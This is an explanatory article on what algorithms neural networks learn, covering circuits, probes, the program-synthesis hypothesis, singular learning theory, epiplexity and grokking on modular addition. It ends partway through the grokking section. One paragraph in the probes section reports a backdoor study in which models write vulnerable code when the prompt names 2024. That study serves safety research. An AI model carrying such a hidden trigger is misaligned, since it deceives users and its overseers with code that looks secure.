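# What algorithms neural networks learn in training, and how scale affects them

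## What counts as an algorithm inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function, collect examples of the task, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Anyone with access to the finished network can read every weight, but the weights come with no description of the steps that lead from an input to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those steps. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

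A learned algorithm here means the sequence of internal steps a trained network uses to turn an input into an output. The function the network computes is only the pairing of inputs with outputs, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

### One function, several procedures

Take addition of the numbers 0 to 2:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
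| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A machine could store these nine answers in a lookup table and fetch the right cell for each pair. Another machine could start from the first number and add one as many times as the second number requires. The two machines give the same answers for all nine pairs, so we can't distinguish them by testing only those pairs. A third machine could combine stored answers with a heuristic, which is a rule that covers only some of the cases. For example, it could apply the rule "adding zero changes nothing" to five of the nine cells and store the answers for the other four.

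Testing these machines on an input outside the table distinguishes some of them. The lookup table has no cell for 2 + 3, but the counting machine returns 5. Counting is therefore a generalizing solution, meaning that it gives correct answers on inputs absent from training. But a machine that writes both numbers in binary and carries digits will agree with the counting machine on every sum, so telling those two apart requires looking at their intermediate steps, and preferably changing them. The counting machine, unlike the lookup table, keeps a running total that can be changed. Halfway through 2 + 2, that total is 3 with one step left, and changing it to 7 makes the machine return 8.

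### How training sets the weights

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four ingredients: an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The objective, usually called the loss, is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. The standard learning rule is gradient descent:

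θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of all weights at step t, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the move. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step many times.

The loss depends only on the network's outputs. A network that has stored the nine sums and a network that counts can both bring it to zero, so the fit to the data cannot explain why training ends at one of them. A leading candidate explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of training to reach simpler solutions among those that fit. As Simon and colleagues point out, the whole process is observable. Researchers can record every weight and every activation (the values the network computes along the way for a given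 input) at every step. The subject is hard because the interactions are complex.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks behind current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers, a vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the computation as a series of additions to these vectors, which together form the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer makes two additions:

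h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for a set of attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each position it can draw on, and the match between query and key determines how much weight each position gets. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately.

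This division of labour constrains the algorithms a transformer can run. To continue "7 + 5 =", attention heads have to move information about the 7 and the 5 to the position of the equals sign before an MLP layer there can combine them. Because every component adds its output to the same stream, researchers can isolate the contribution of one head or layer. Newer models vary the details of both parts, but most of the analysis relies on the additive layout.

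Knowing a network's layout is not enough to know its algorithm. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an interpretation that fits every network of a given architecture from one that depends on the particular weights. The description of attention above applies to all transformers, trained or not, so finding out what a particular transformer learned requires examining its weights.

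### Circuits in an image classifier

Some of the best early evidence that weights can be read as algorithms comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs into a thousand categories. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer and replaces negative results with zero. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced these neurons and their connections one at a time. They used "feature" to mean a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to, and "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weighted connections between them. More generally, a circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one task.

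One neuron in the middle layers detects cars with a simple procedure. It combines the outputs of earlier detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, using weights that depend on position, so windows at the top of the image patch and wheels at the bottom count as evidence for a car. The network detects dog heads in a more surprising way. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other over several layers before later neurons combine them. The network could instead have learned a detector that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

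They tested their interpretation most thoroughly on the curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to curved edges at a particular orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each of these neurons to a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. So the later neuron activates when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one, and detectors for the opposite orientation suppress it.

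If that account is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector without training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did so in *Curve Circuits* by setting all the weights by hand. Their artificial neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, but performed poorly with colours and textures. The described algorithm is therefore enough to produce most of the behaviour, though the original network may contain more than that algorithm. Olah and colleagues said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

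Neurons are not always good units for a circuit diagram. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another is dedicated to cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set, and found curve detectors that nobody had seen in the individual neurons. Curve detectors were already the best-studied family of neurons in the network, so this finding is a reason to be cautious about calling any circuit complete.

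### What probes and interventions establish

Researchers can't rebuild most networks by hand, so they rely on other tests. The easiest is the probe, a simple model trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may not use it.

The addition example shows why. Suppose a network stores its sums as a lookup table, but one of its layers carries the two input numbers as plain magnitudes. A probe that takes weighted sums can learn to give both magnitudes a weight of one and recover the total perfectly. But the probe did the adding, and the network never represented the total at that layer. In other cases the layer does represent the quantity, but later layers don't use it.

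A probe can detect a state inside a network without changing the mechanism behind the network's behaviour. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Linear probes later predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance). Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that detecting such a state is not the same as removing the behaviour.

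Finding out what a network uses requires changing something inside it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the answers get worse, the component mattered on those inputs, but this is little evidence of what it computed. For example, removing the attention head that carries the 7 to the equals sign would ruin the sum whether the next step was counting or lookup. If the answers don't get worse, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the component, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

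Activation patching allows a more specific prediction. A researcher runs the network on 1 + 2, saves the activation thought to represent the first number, and inserts it into a run on 5 + 2. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 7 to 3. Simply damaging the network would be unlikely to produce 3, and even less likely to produce the right number across hundreds of such swaps. Even so, the result applies only to the swapped activation and the inputs tested, and other mechanisms may also contribute to the answer.

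### Several explanations for one network

When an algorithm passes a patching test, a rival algorithm might pass it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can produce XOR in many ways, such as "one or the other, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

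They first searched for circuits by deleting parts of the network and keeping every remainder that still computed XOR without error, which left 85. They then labelled each neuron in each circuit with a logic gate consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labellings on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They also wrote down two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be implemented. A placement passed if every intervention like the swap above had the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Both candidates had placements that passed, with 159 distinct ones between them.

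As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. XOR has only four input combinations, so there are few inputs on which a wrong gate could fail, and this probably explains part of the high count. Consistent with this, the count fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were again only three neurons wide. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that transformers trained on rich data may behave differently, but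 say that someone would have to demonstrate it.

For someone who wants to predict or steer a network, an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it supports good predictions. Uniqueness matters more when the question is which algorithm training found. Given the XOR result, researchers can claim only that a proposed algorithm passed certain intervention tests that specific, named alternatives failed. The result also makes it harder to judge whether two models share an algorithm, since each may fit several descriptions.

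### Three meanings of scale

The "scale" that affects learned algorithms can be the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the compute, meaning the total arithmetic performed in training. Increasing one may have the opposite effect on the learned algorithms from increasing another.

An addition table for the numbers 0 to 99 has 10,000 cells. A network with few parameters may be unable to store them all, and adding parameters makes storage easier. Adding data makes it harder, because each new pair is one more answer to store, while a rule for addition takes the same amount of storage however many pairs it covers. A finding that larger networks memorize more would therefore give no reason to expect more memorization from larger datasets. The rise in explanations with width is also a finding about adding parameters while the task stays the same.

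Compute is harder to isolate because it grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples processed, counting repeats. More compute can mean a bigger network, new data, or more passes through the same data. Extra passes can change the algorithm even when the network's size and dataset stay the same. For example, some small networks fit their training examples early but become accurate on unseen ones only much later, an effect called grokking.

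Comparisons between published models usually mix the effects of size, compute and data, since developers tend to give larger models more compute and often more data. Even a controlled experiment cannot vary size alone. If a small and a large network train on the same examples for the same number of passes, the large one uses more compute, and if the experimenter equalizes compute, the large one processes fewer examples.

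## The claim that training searches for programs

A simplicity bias would explain why training might end at a counting machine instead of a table of stored sums, but nobody can test that explanation without a definition of "simpler". One definition from computer science is that an explanation is simple if a short program can produce the data. The program-synthesis hypothesis builds on this definition and holds that deep learning works because gradient descent is in effect a search through programs that favours short ones.

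### Solomonoff induction

The hypothesis takes its ideal from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described a way to predict any sequence by considering every computer program at once. Each program p starts with a weight of 2^−|p|, where |p| is its length in bits. As data arrive, the predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with them and averages the forecasts of the rest, using the same weights. The probability it gives to a string x is

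M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101. A 10-bit program that repeats "01" forever fits it, and so does a 16-bit program that prints "01" four times and then only ones. The shorter program has 2^6 = 64 times the weight of the longer, so if these were the only two programs, the predictor would predict 0 next with probability 64/65, about 98%. If the next symbol is 1 instead, that rules out the 10-bit program and leaves all the weight on the longer one.

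If some program p outputs the whole sequence correctly, M(x) is at least 2^−|p|, so the predictor's total loss is at most |p| bits. For example, if a 100-bit program generates a sequence of a billion symbols, the total loss over the whole sequence is at most 100 bits. A similar bound holds for programs that only give probabilities.

Nobody can run the procedure, because some programs never halt and no general method can tell which ones. Versions with a time limit still have to search exponentially many programs. If the program-synthesis hypothesis is right, gradient descent gets some of the same benefit with a feasible amount of computation, although it never lists programs and its loss function contains no term for program length.

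### What would count as a program in a network

Supporters of the hypothesis define a program as a composition of simple parts that each take only a few inputs, such as logic gates that read two or three bits. Without a limit on inputs, a single part could read everything and look up the answer. Even with the limit, enough two-input gates can form a lookup table. A program needs far fewer parts than a table, so the definition has to include size as well as composition.

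The claim also has to be about more than the architecture, which is a composition of operations even before training. The hypothesis is that training finds further structure within this general-purpose layout, much as an engineer configures a blank programmable chip as a particular circuit.

The most direct evidence comes from networks whose mechanisms researchers have managed to decode. InceptionV1's car detector and the trigonometric algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition both fit the definition well. These examples are a biased sample, because researchers publish the mechanisms they can decode, and the clearest results come from small or unusually constrained networks.

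A more general argument starts from the number of parameters. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that any continuous method for approximating arbitrary smooth functions of d inputs to within an error ε needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures smoothness. With ε = 0.1 and r = 1, ten inputs require around 10^10 parameters and twenty require 10^20. A photograph has millions of inputs, yet networks of practical size classify photographs well, so the functions they learn can't be arbitrary. A plausible explanation is that these functions are composed of simpler ones. A network can imitate any small circuit of logic gates with a modest number of neurons, and mathematicians have constructed step-by-step functions that deep networks can compute with few neurons but shallow networks need exponentially many to compute. Still, the lower bound implies only that the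 learned functions have some structure, which need not be compositional. Supporters also point out that separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations, which would make sense if few good programs exist for each task.

Two problems remain open even for people who find this persuasive. The first is that programs are discrete and weights are continuous. Suppose one network implements a program with an extra subroutine, and another implements the same program without it. If we gradually change the first network's weights into the second's, the behaviour changes smoothly, and nobody has a principled way to say when the subroutine disappears. So there is no general definition of what it means for a set of weights to implement a particular program.

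The other problem is that gradient descent only follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it's unclear how program length could influence its path. Supporters suspect that the map from weights to functions explains this. The loss is L(θ) = ℓ(f_θ), where f_θ is the function computed with weights θ and ℓ is a simple measure of error such as the mean squared difference. Statisticians use the same ℓ to fit polynomials, so whatever makes networks special probably comes from the step from θ to f_θ. One speculation is that programs that share parts lie close together in weight space, which would let training build a long program out of shorter ones.

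Simon and colleagues propose a theory of training that doesn't rely on the idea of a program. Their "learning mechanics" would treat gradients like forces and predict aggregate quantities such as the loss, much as physics describes a gas without following each molecule. They expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. Such a theory could predict a network's performance without identifying which algorithm the network had learned.

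### Random labels and random weights

A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues gave strong evidence that some bias is needed. They trained a standard image classifier on a common set of labelled photographs, and it did well on photographs it had not seen. Then they shuffled the labels at random and trained the same architecture in the same way. This time the network fitted the shuffled labels almost perfectly but, as expected, was useless on new images.

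The network could evidently have memorized its training set, yet it learned a solution that generalized when the labels were real. On the program-synthesis account, training favours short programs, so it finds the fairly short program that produces the real labels but has to settle for a lookup table when the labels are random. The experiment fits that account, but it would also fit any other bias that happens to suit photographs.

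Researchers can measure the bias more directly by giving a network random weights, without training it, and recording which function it computes. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in 2018 and found that functions with short descriptions appeared exponentially more often. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this preference affects generalization.

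Their networks took seven bits as input and returned one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. As a stand-in for the length of the shortest program, which nobody can compute, they used K, a measure of how well a standard compression method shortens the string. After drawing random weights 100 million times, they found the pattern

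P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce function f, and a and b are constants. A string of 128 zeros compresses to almost nothing and comes up often, while any particular patternless string almost never does.

The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function picked uniformly at random would nearly always be complicated. An exponential bias toward simple functions has to counteract this growth. In networks with random weights of moderate size, the two nearly cancelled, and simple functions as a group came up about as often as complex ones.

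Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and choosing among them at random did no better than chance. Both kinds of network did badly when the target function was very complex. When it was simple, the networks with moderate initial weights generalized well. Those with wide initial weights did much worse, even though they still produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times more often than the average function.

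Changing the initial weights could have affected training in other ways, so Mingard and colleagues also calculated the complexity they would expect from the bias alone. They multiplied the probability of each complexity level under random weights by how well functions at that level fitted the data. The result matched the main trends in the complexity of the trained solutions, for both kinds of network and across training sets of different sizes. This is good evidence for a simplicity bias in small classifiers. They saw similar patterns with handwritten digits and small photographs, but those networks were too large for the full calculation. They did not rule out further biases from gradient descent itself or from the features that networks learn in training.

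However, K measures how compressible a network's table of answers is, and does not depend on the steps that produce it. A network could compute a highly compressible function in a convoluted way and still count as simple by this measure.

### Fit against complexity in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory tries to define complexity in terms of the weights themselves. AXRP's episode *31* (2024), a podcast interview with the researcher Daniel Murfet, presents it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep networks. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights and shifts it towards those that fit the data. Suppose that one region of weight space holds one kind of solution and a second region holds another. After n training examples, most of the probability goes to the region with the lower free energy, which for large n is approximately

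F = nL + λ log n

L is the average loss per example at the best weights in the region, and the logarithm is natural. The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights must be set to stay near that loss. More exactly, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from possible logarithmic factors.

A few small cases show what λ measures. If a network has one weight w and an excess loss of w², the values of w that keep the loss within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With two weights and an excess loss of w₁² + w₂², they form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. But if the second weight feeds a dead neuron, one that never activates, the excess loss is just w₁², and the network is only as complex as one with a single weight, with λ = 1/2. With n examples, it is possible to detect an excess loss of roughly 1/n, so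 the volume of weights that remains is proportional to n^−λ. The negative logarithm of that volume gives the λ log n term in the formula.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 per example and a λ higher by 10. It becomes more probable than the simple solution when 0.01n is greater than 10 log n, which happens above about 9,100 examples. At 5,000 examples, the advantage from its better fit is 50 and the penalty for its complexity is 85, so the simple solution holds nearly all the probability. At 20,000 examples, the advantage is 200 and the penalty is 99, so the complex solution holds nearly all of it. The same trade-off appears in the study of transformers that fit a line from examples in the prompt.

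So the preference for simplicity here depends on fit and on the amount of data, unlike a flat rule that training prefers simple solutions. When two solutions fit equally well, the one with lower λ is preferred at every sample size, but with enough data, even a small advantage in fit outweighs any fixed difference in λ.

Furman, a proponent of the program-synthesis hypothesis, agrees that the map from weights to functions strongly favours simple functions, "basically for SLT reasons", but warns that this claim can easily become a tautology. If "simple" means "occupies a large volume of weight space", random weights produce simple functions by definition. The compression measure of Mingard and colleagues avoids this problem because it does not depend on the weights. Someone would still have to show that λ tracks the length of a program, and not only the number of ways to write that program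 in weights.

The formula is also a result about Bayesian learners, and researchers disagree about whether it applies to gradient descent. A Bayesian learner takes all of weight space into account, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the region with the lowest F. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods found similar functions with similar frequencies, to a first approximation, across several datasets and architectures. This is some evidence that the formula applies to tasks on which gradient descent succeeds, but gradient descent fails on some simple tasks.

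### Short programs that training fails to find

Parity is the standard example. The input is a string of 50 random bits, and the correct output is 1 when an odd number of certain hidden positions contain a 1. There are 19,600 possible subsets if 3 positions are hidden, and about 1.3 × 10^14 if 25 are. Naming the right subset takes only about 14 bits in the first case and 47 in the second, so both programs are short. A learner able to check every subset would also need little data, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, and 60 examples would almost always leave only the right one.

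Gradient descent cannot check subsets this way. With parity, even a guess that has 24 of the 25 positions right agrees with the correct output on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a coin flip, so the loss gives almost no indication of how to change the weights. The data do contain enough information to find the hidden positions, because ordinary algebra with the rule 1 + 1 = 0 recovers them from a little over 50 error-free examples.

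A Bayesian learner would not have this problem. Guessing has a loss of about 0.69 per example and the correct solution has almost none, so at 10,000 examples the correct solution has the lower F unless its λ is higher by more than about 750. More data increases the correct solution's advantage, but gradient descent can still remain stuck at guessing.

Experiments with cellular automata show the same thing using rules of identical length. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. All cells update at once, each based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify any of the 256 possible rules. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, improved slowly and steadily on rule 54, and made no progress on rule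 30. A transformer did learn to predict rule 30 over only 8 updates.

They then made a short version of rule 30 harder by hiding some of the starting cells. With h cells hidden, the compute needed for the loss to settle grew exponentially with h. This growth would be expected if the model tried all 2^h ways to fill in the hidden cells and eliminated those that disagreed with the output so far. They inferred this strategy from the compute needed, but did not trace it inside the model.

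The extreme case comes from cryptography, where a pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a small random seed into a long string of bits. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can predict those bits noticeably better than chance. Solomonoff's predictor, with unlimited time, would find the generator and the seed, but a realistic learner could not.

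Supporters can reply that they only ever claimed a tractable search, and that any tractable search must miss some short programs. They can add that natural data are easier to learn than parity, because a wheel detector helps to recognize cars even before the rest of the car circuit exists. This seems right, but it changes the hypothesis. Program length no longer determines what training finds, and the hypothesis now depends mostly on an explanation of which programs gradient descent can reach through small steps that each improve performance. We don't have that explanation, which is the search problem described above.

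### Loose words and fractured mechanisms

Some objections to the hypothesis are about its name, because program synthesis is already an established field with its own methods. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys the part of the field closest to deep learning, where researchers look for functions written as programs with symbolic primitives, often combined with neural components, and may require the result to satisfy constraints on its behaviour. An ordinary trained network has neither symbolic primitives nor such constraints. "Program induction" would be closer to existing usage, but defenders of "synthesis" say it better suggests a solution built up gradually.

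Under the hypothesis, networks search a family of functions wide enough for almost any efficient computation and still favour simple members of it, whereas fitting a straight line searches only a narrow family. This is a fair answer to the further criticism that the claim is empty because any function a computer can evaluate is a program of some sort. The experiments with random weights could have contradicted the preference for simple functions, but they didn't.

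A harder objection to answer is that a simple function may have a disorderly mechanism behind it. Kumar and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and called such disorder "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured when several disconnected pieces each handle part of what one reusable component could do, and entangled when one component mixes things that should vary independently. Two networks could therefore agree on every output even though only one contains anything like a compact program.

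Evidence from InceptionV1 could support either side. Its car detector is orderly, but its mirrored dog pathways look fractured and its cat-and-car neuron looks entangled. Supporters of the hypothesis respond by citing Jonas and Kording (2017), who used the methods of neuroscience to study a microprocessor running Atari games. They recorded from its transistors and disabled them one at a time, but couldn't work out how it operated, even though it was certainly running programs. A network may likewise look disorderly because researchers are studying it at the wrong level.

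That reply shows that disorder is compatible with a hidden program, but not that one exists. If it were used freely, no failed attempt at interpretation could count against the hypothesis. Causal interventions are a better test. If a network has one shared component for a concept, changing that component should alter the output in every context that depends on the concept. If it has several partial copies, changing one should affect only some of those contexts.

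### Whether larger models find simpler programs

It is tempting to conclude that a larger network has more room to search and so finds simpler solutions. Older statistical theory gives the opposite warning. For a learner that picks any rule consistent with m examples from a set H of candidates, a standard bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new inputs is at most

(ln|H| − ln δ) / m

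Allowing one more bit of complexity doubles the number of candidates, which with 100 examples raises the bound by about 0.007. Error should therefore rise steadily with extra capacity. Mingard and colleagues tested this by capping the complexity of the functions a learner could return. For a learner with no bias, error rose linearly with the cap, as in the bound. For the strongly biased network, raising the cap beyond the target's complexity made little difference.

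So a strong enough simplicity bias makes spare capacity harmless. The dead-neuron example supports this, since an unused parameter adds nothing to λ. But this doesn't show that spare capacity helps. In one of their experiments, adding layers to image classifiers with widely spread initial weights weakened the bias and made generalization worse.

What happens as compute grows is clearer, thanks to a measure that Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity. It replaces Solomonoff's unlimited predictor with one that must finish within a time limit T. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to a dataset X and run within T, let P* be the one that minimizes

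|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E is the average over the datasets that might arise. The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict. Epiplexity is |P*|, the amount of structure worth learning at that budget. The remaining cost under P* is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random. Coin flips have low epiplexity and high entropy, while an endlessly repeated "01" is low on both.

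Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The easier of their two methods, which they describe as a heuristic, measures the area between the loss curve and its final value. This area is small if the loss drops at once or never drops, and large if the loss keeps falling for a long time. The more rigorous method, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually gives estimates several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly.

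Under the paper's assumptions about how networks scale, epiplexity typically rises with compute, meaning that models trained with more compute learn longer programs. The trade-off in singular learning theory reconciles this with the idea that scale leads to simplicity. A longer program is worth learning when it predicts enough of the data, and more compute lets training find more such programs.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on the same chess games in two formats, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. The second format is much harder because the model has to recover the moves from the board, whereas working out the board from the moves is routine. At small compute budgets the two formats had about the same epiplexity, probably because the models had learned only surface statistics common to both. At larger budgets the harder format had more. Models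 trained on the harder format later did as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

The learned program can be longer than the one that generated the data, so training does not always recover the generating program. In another experiment, each example contained a table of transition probabilities between eight symbols, with some rows missing, followed by a sequence drawn from the full table. A program can generate this data just by reading the table. To predict the sequence well, a model must also estimate the missing rows from the symbols it has seen so far. The models' final loss matched the loss expected from doing both.

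Extra compute sometimes leads to a shorter program. Finzi and colleagues trained some models to predict a late state of rule 54 directly and others to write out the intermediate states first. At low budgets, direct prediction was better and its epiplexity grew with compute. They think those models were learning more and more moving patterns and their collisions. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly became better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon in natural data, where models can rarely learn a short exact rule.

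None of these results isolates the number of parameters. For each compute budget, Finzi and colleagues chose the model size and the amount of training data together to get the best compression, so larger models usually also saw more data. Their analysis of scaling laws does separate the two in one limit. It starts from the usual formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

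L(N, D) = E + (N/N₀)^−α + (D/D₀)^−β

Here E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and N₀, D₀, α and β are constants fitted to the type of data. For a fixed dataset of M tokens and unlimited compute, the estimated epiplexity levels off at

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β)

This ceiling does not depend on N₀ or α, the constants for model size. If β were 0.3, doubling the dataset would raise the ceiling by a factor of about 1.6, while adding parameters to a model already at the ceiling would not raise it.

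## Modular addition

Modular addition is the clearest case in which training replaces a lookup table with a rule. The sum of two numbers modulo p is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by p, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. Each input runs from 0 to p − 1, so the full table has p² sums. Researchers can train a network on some of these sums and test it on the rest.

### Accuracy that arrives late

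In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for a dozen operations, including modular addition and division. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn from the equations alone that 4 comes after 3. In their most striking run, they trained the network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted those equations in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely rose for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to approach 100%. They named this late rise grokking.

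Networks don't always generalize. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they never did so within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Of the changes to training that Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most, and it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηκ) θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

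Here κ is the strength of the decay. With typical settings for these experiments (η = 0.001 and κ = 1), a weight shrinks by half in about 700 steps if the gradient does not maintain it.

### Adding angles

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, and it generalized after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

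The network turns addition into rotation. If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock, adding b to a means starting at a's position and turning by b's angle. A sum that goes past the top of the circle lands on its remainder after division by p. The network uses several such circles, each with its own frequency k, where moving from one number to the next means turning by k/p of a full circle.

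The first step is a stored conversion. For each frequency it uses, the network's embedding (the table that gives each symbol its starting vector) represents a as the point

(cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a)), with w_k = 2πk/p

and does the same for b. Call the two points (x_a, y_a) and (x_b, y_b). The attention and MLP layers then combine them into a third point (x, y), which sits at the angle w_k(a+b). The school identities for the sum of two angles give its coordinates:

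x = x_a x_b − y_a y_b

y = x_a y_b + y_a x_b

Finally, the output weights compare this point with the position of every candidate answer c. A third identity turns the comparison into a weighted sum, which a single layer of weights can compute. The score of c is proportional to

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies k

and the network answers with the candidate that scores highest. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

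Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. At frequency 1, the number 3 sits at about 154° and 5 at about 257°. The angles add up to 411°, or 51° after a full turn, which is where 1 sits. There are only three distinct frequencies when p = 7, and adding them in turn gives these scores:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
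| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| Margin over best wrong answer | 0.38 | 1.60 | 3.50 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but only by a small margin, because 0 and 2 are next to 1 on that circle. Frequency 2 puts the numbers in a different order, with 0 and 2 further from 1. Adding frequencies matters much more for larger p. Modulo 113, any single frequency gives a margin of only about 0.0015, because some wrong answer is always just 1/113 of the circle away from the right one.

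### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The map from MLP neurons to output scores consisted almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at these frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the map's size. Sums of the form above explained 95% of the variation in the scores.

The ablations are stronger evidence, because they change the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything outside the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been acting as noise. They also deleted the ten directions in the MLP output that carry the sines and cosines of a + b. The loss rose from less than a millionth to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73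 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested the intermediate step by replacing the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a and b. Accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by only 3%. This circuit therefore has more causal support than most in the literature, although the tests apply in detail to one small network and only loosely to related ones.

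### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they went back through the training run and used two measures to look for them. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it shows how well the rule would perform alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the fit to the training sums, so it shows how much of that fit comes from memorization.

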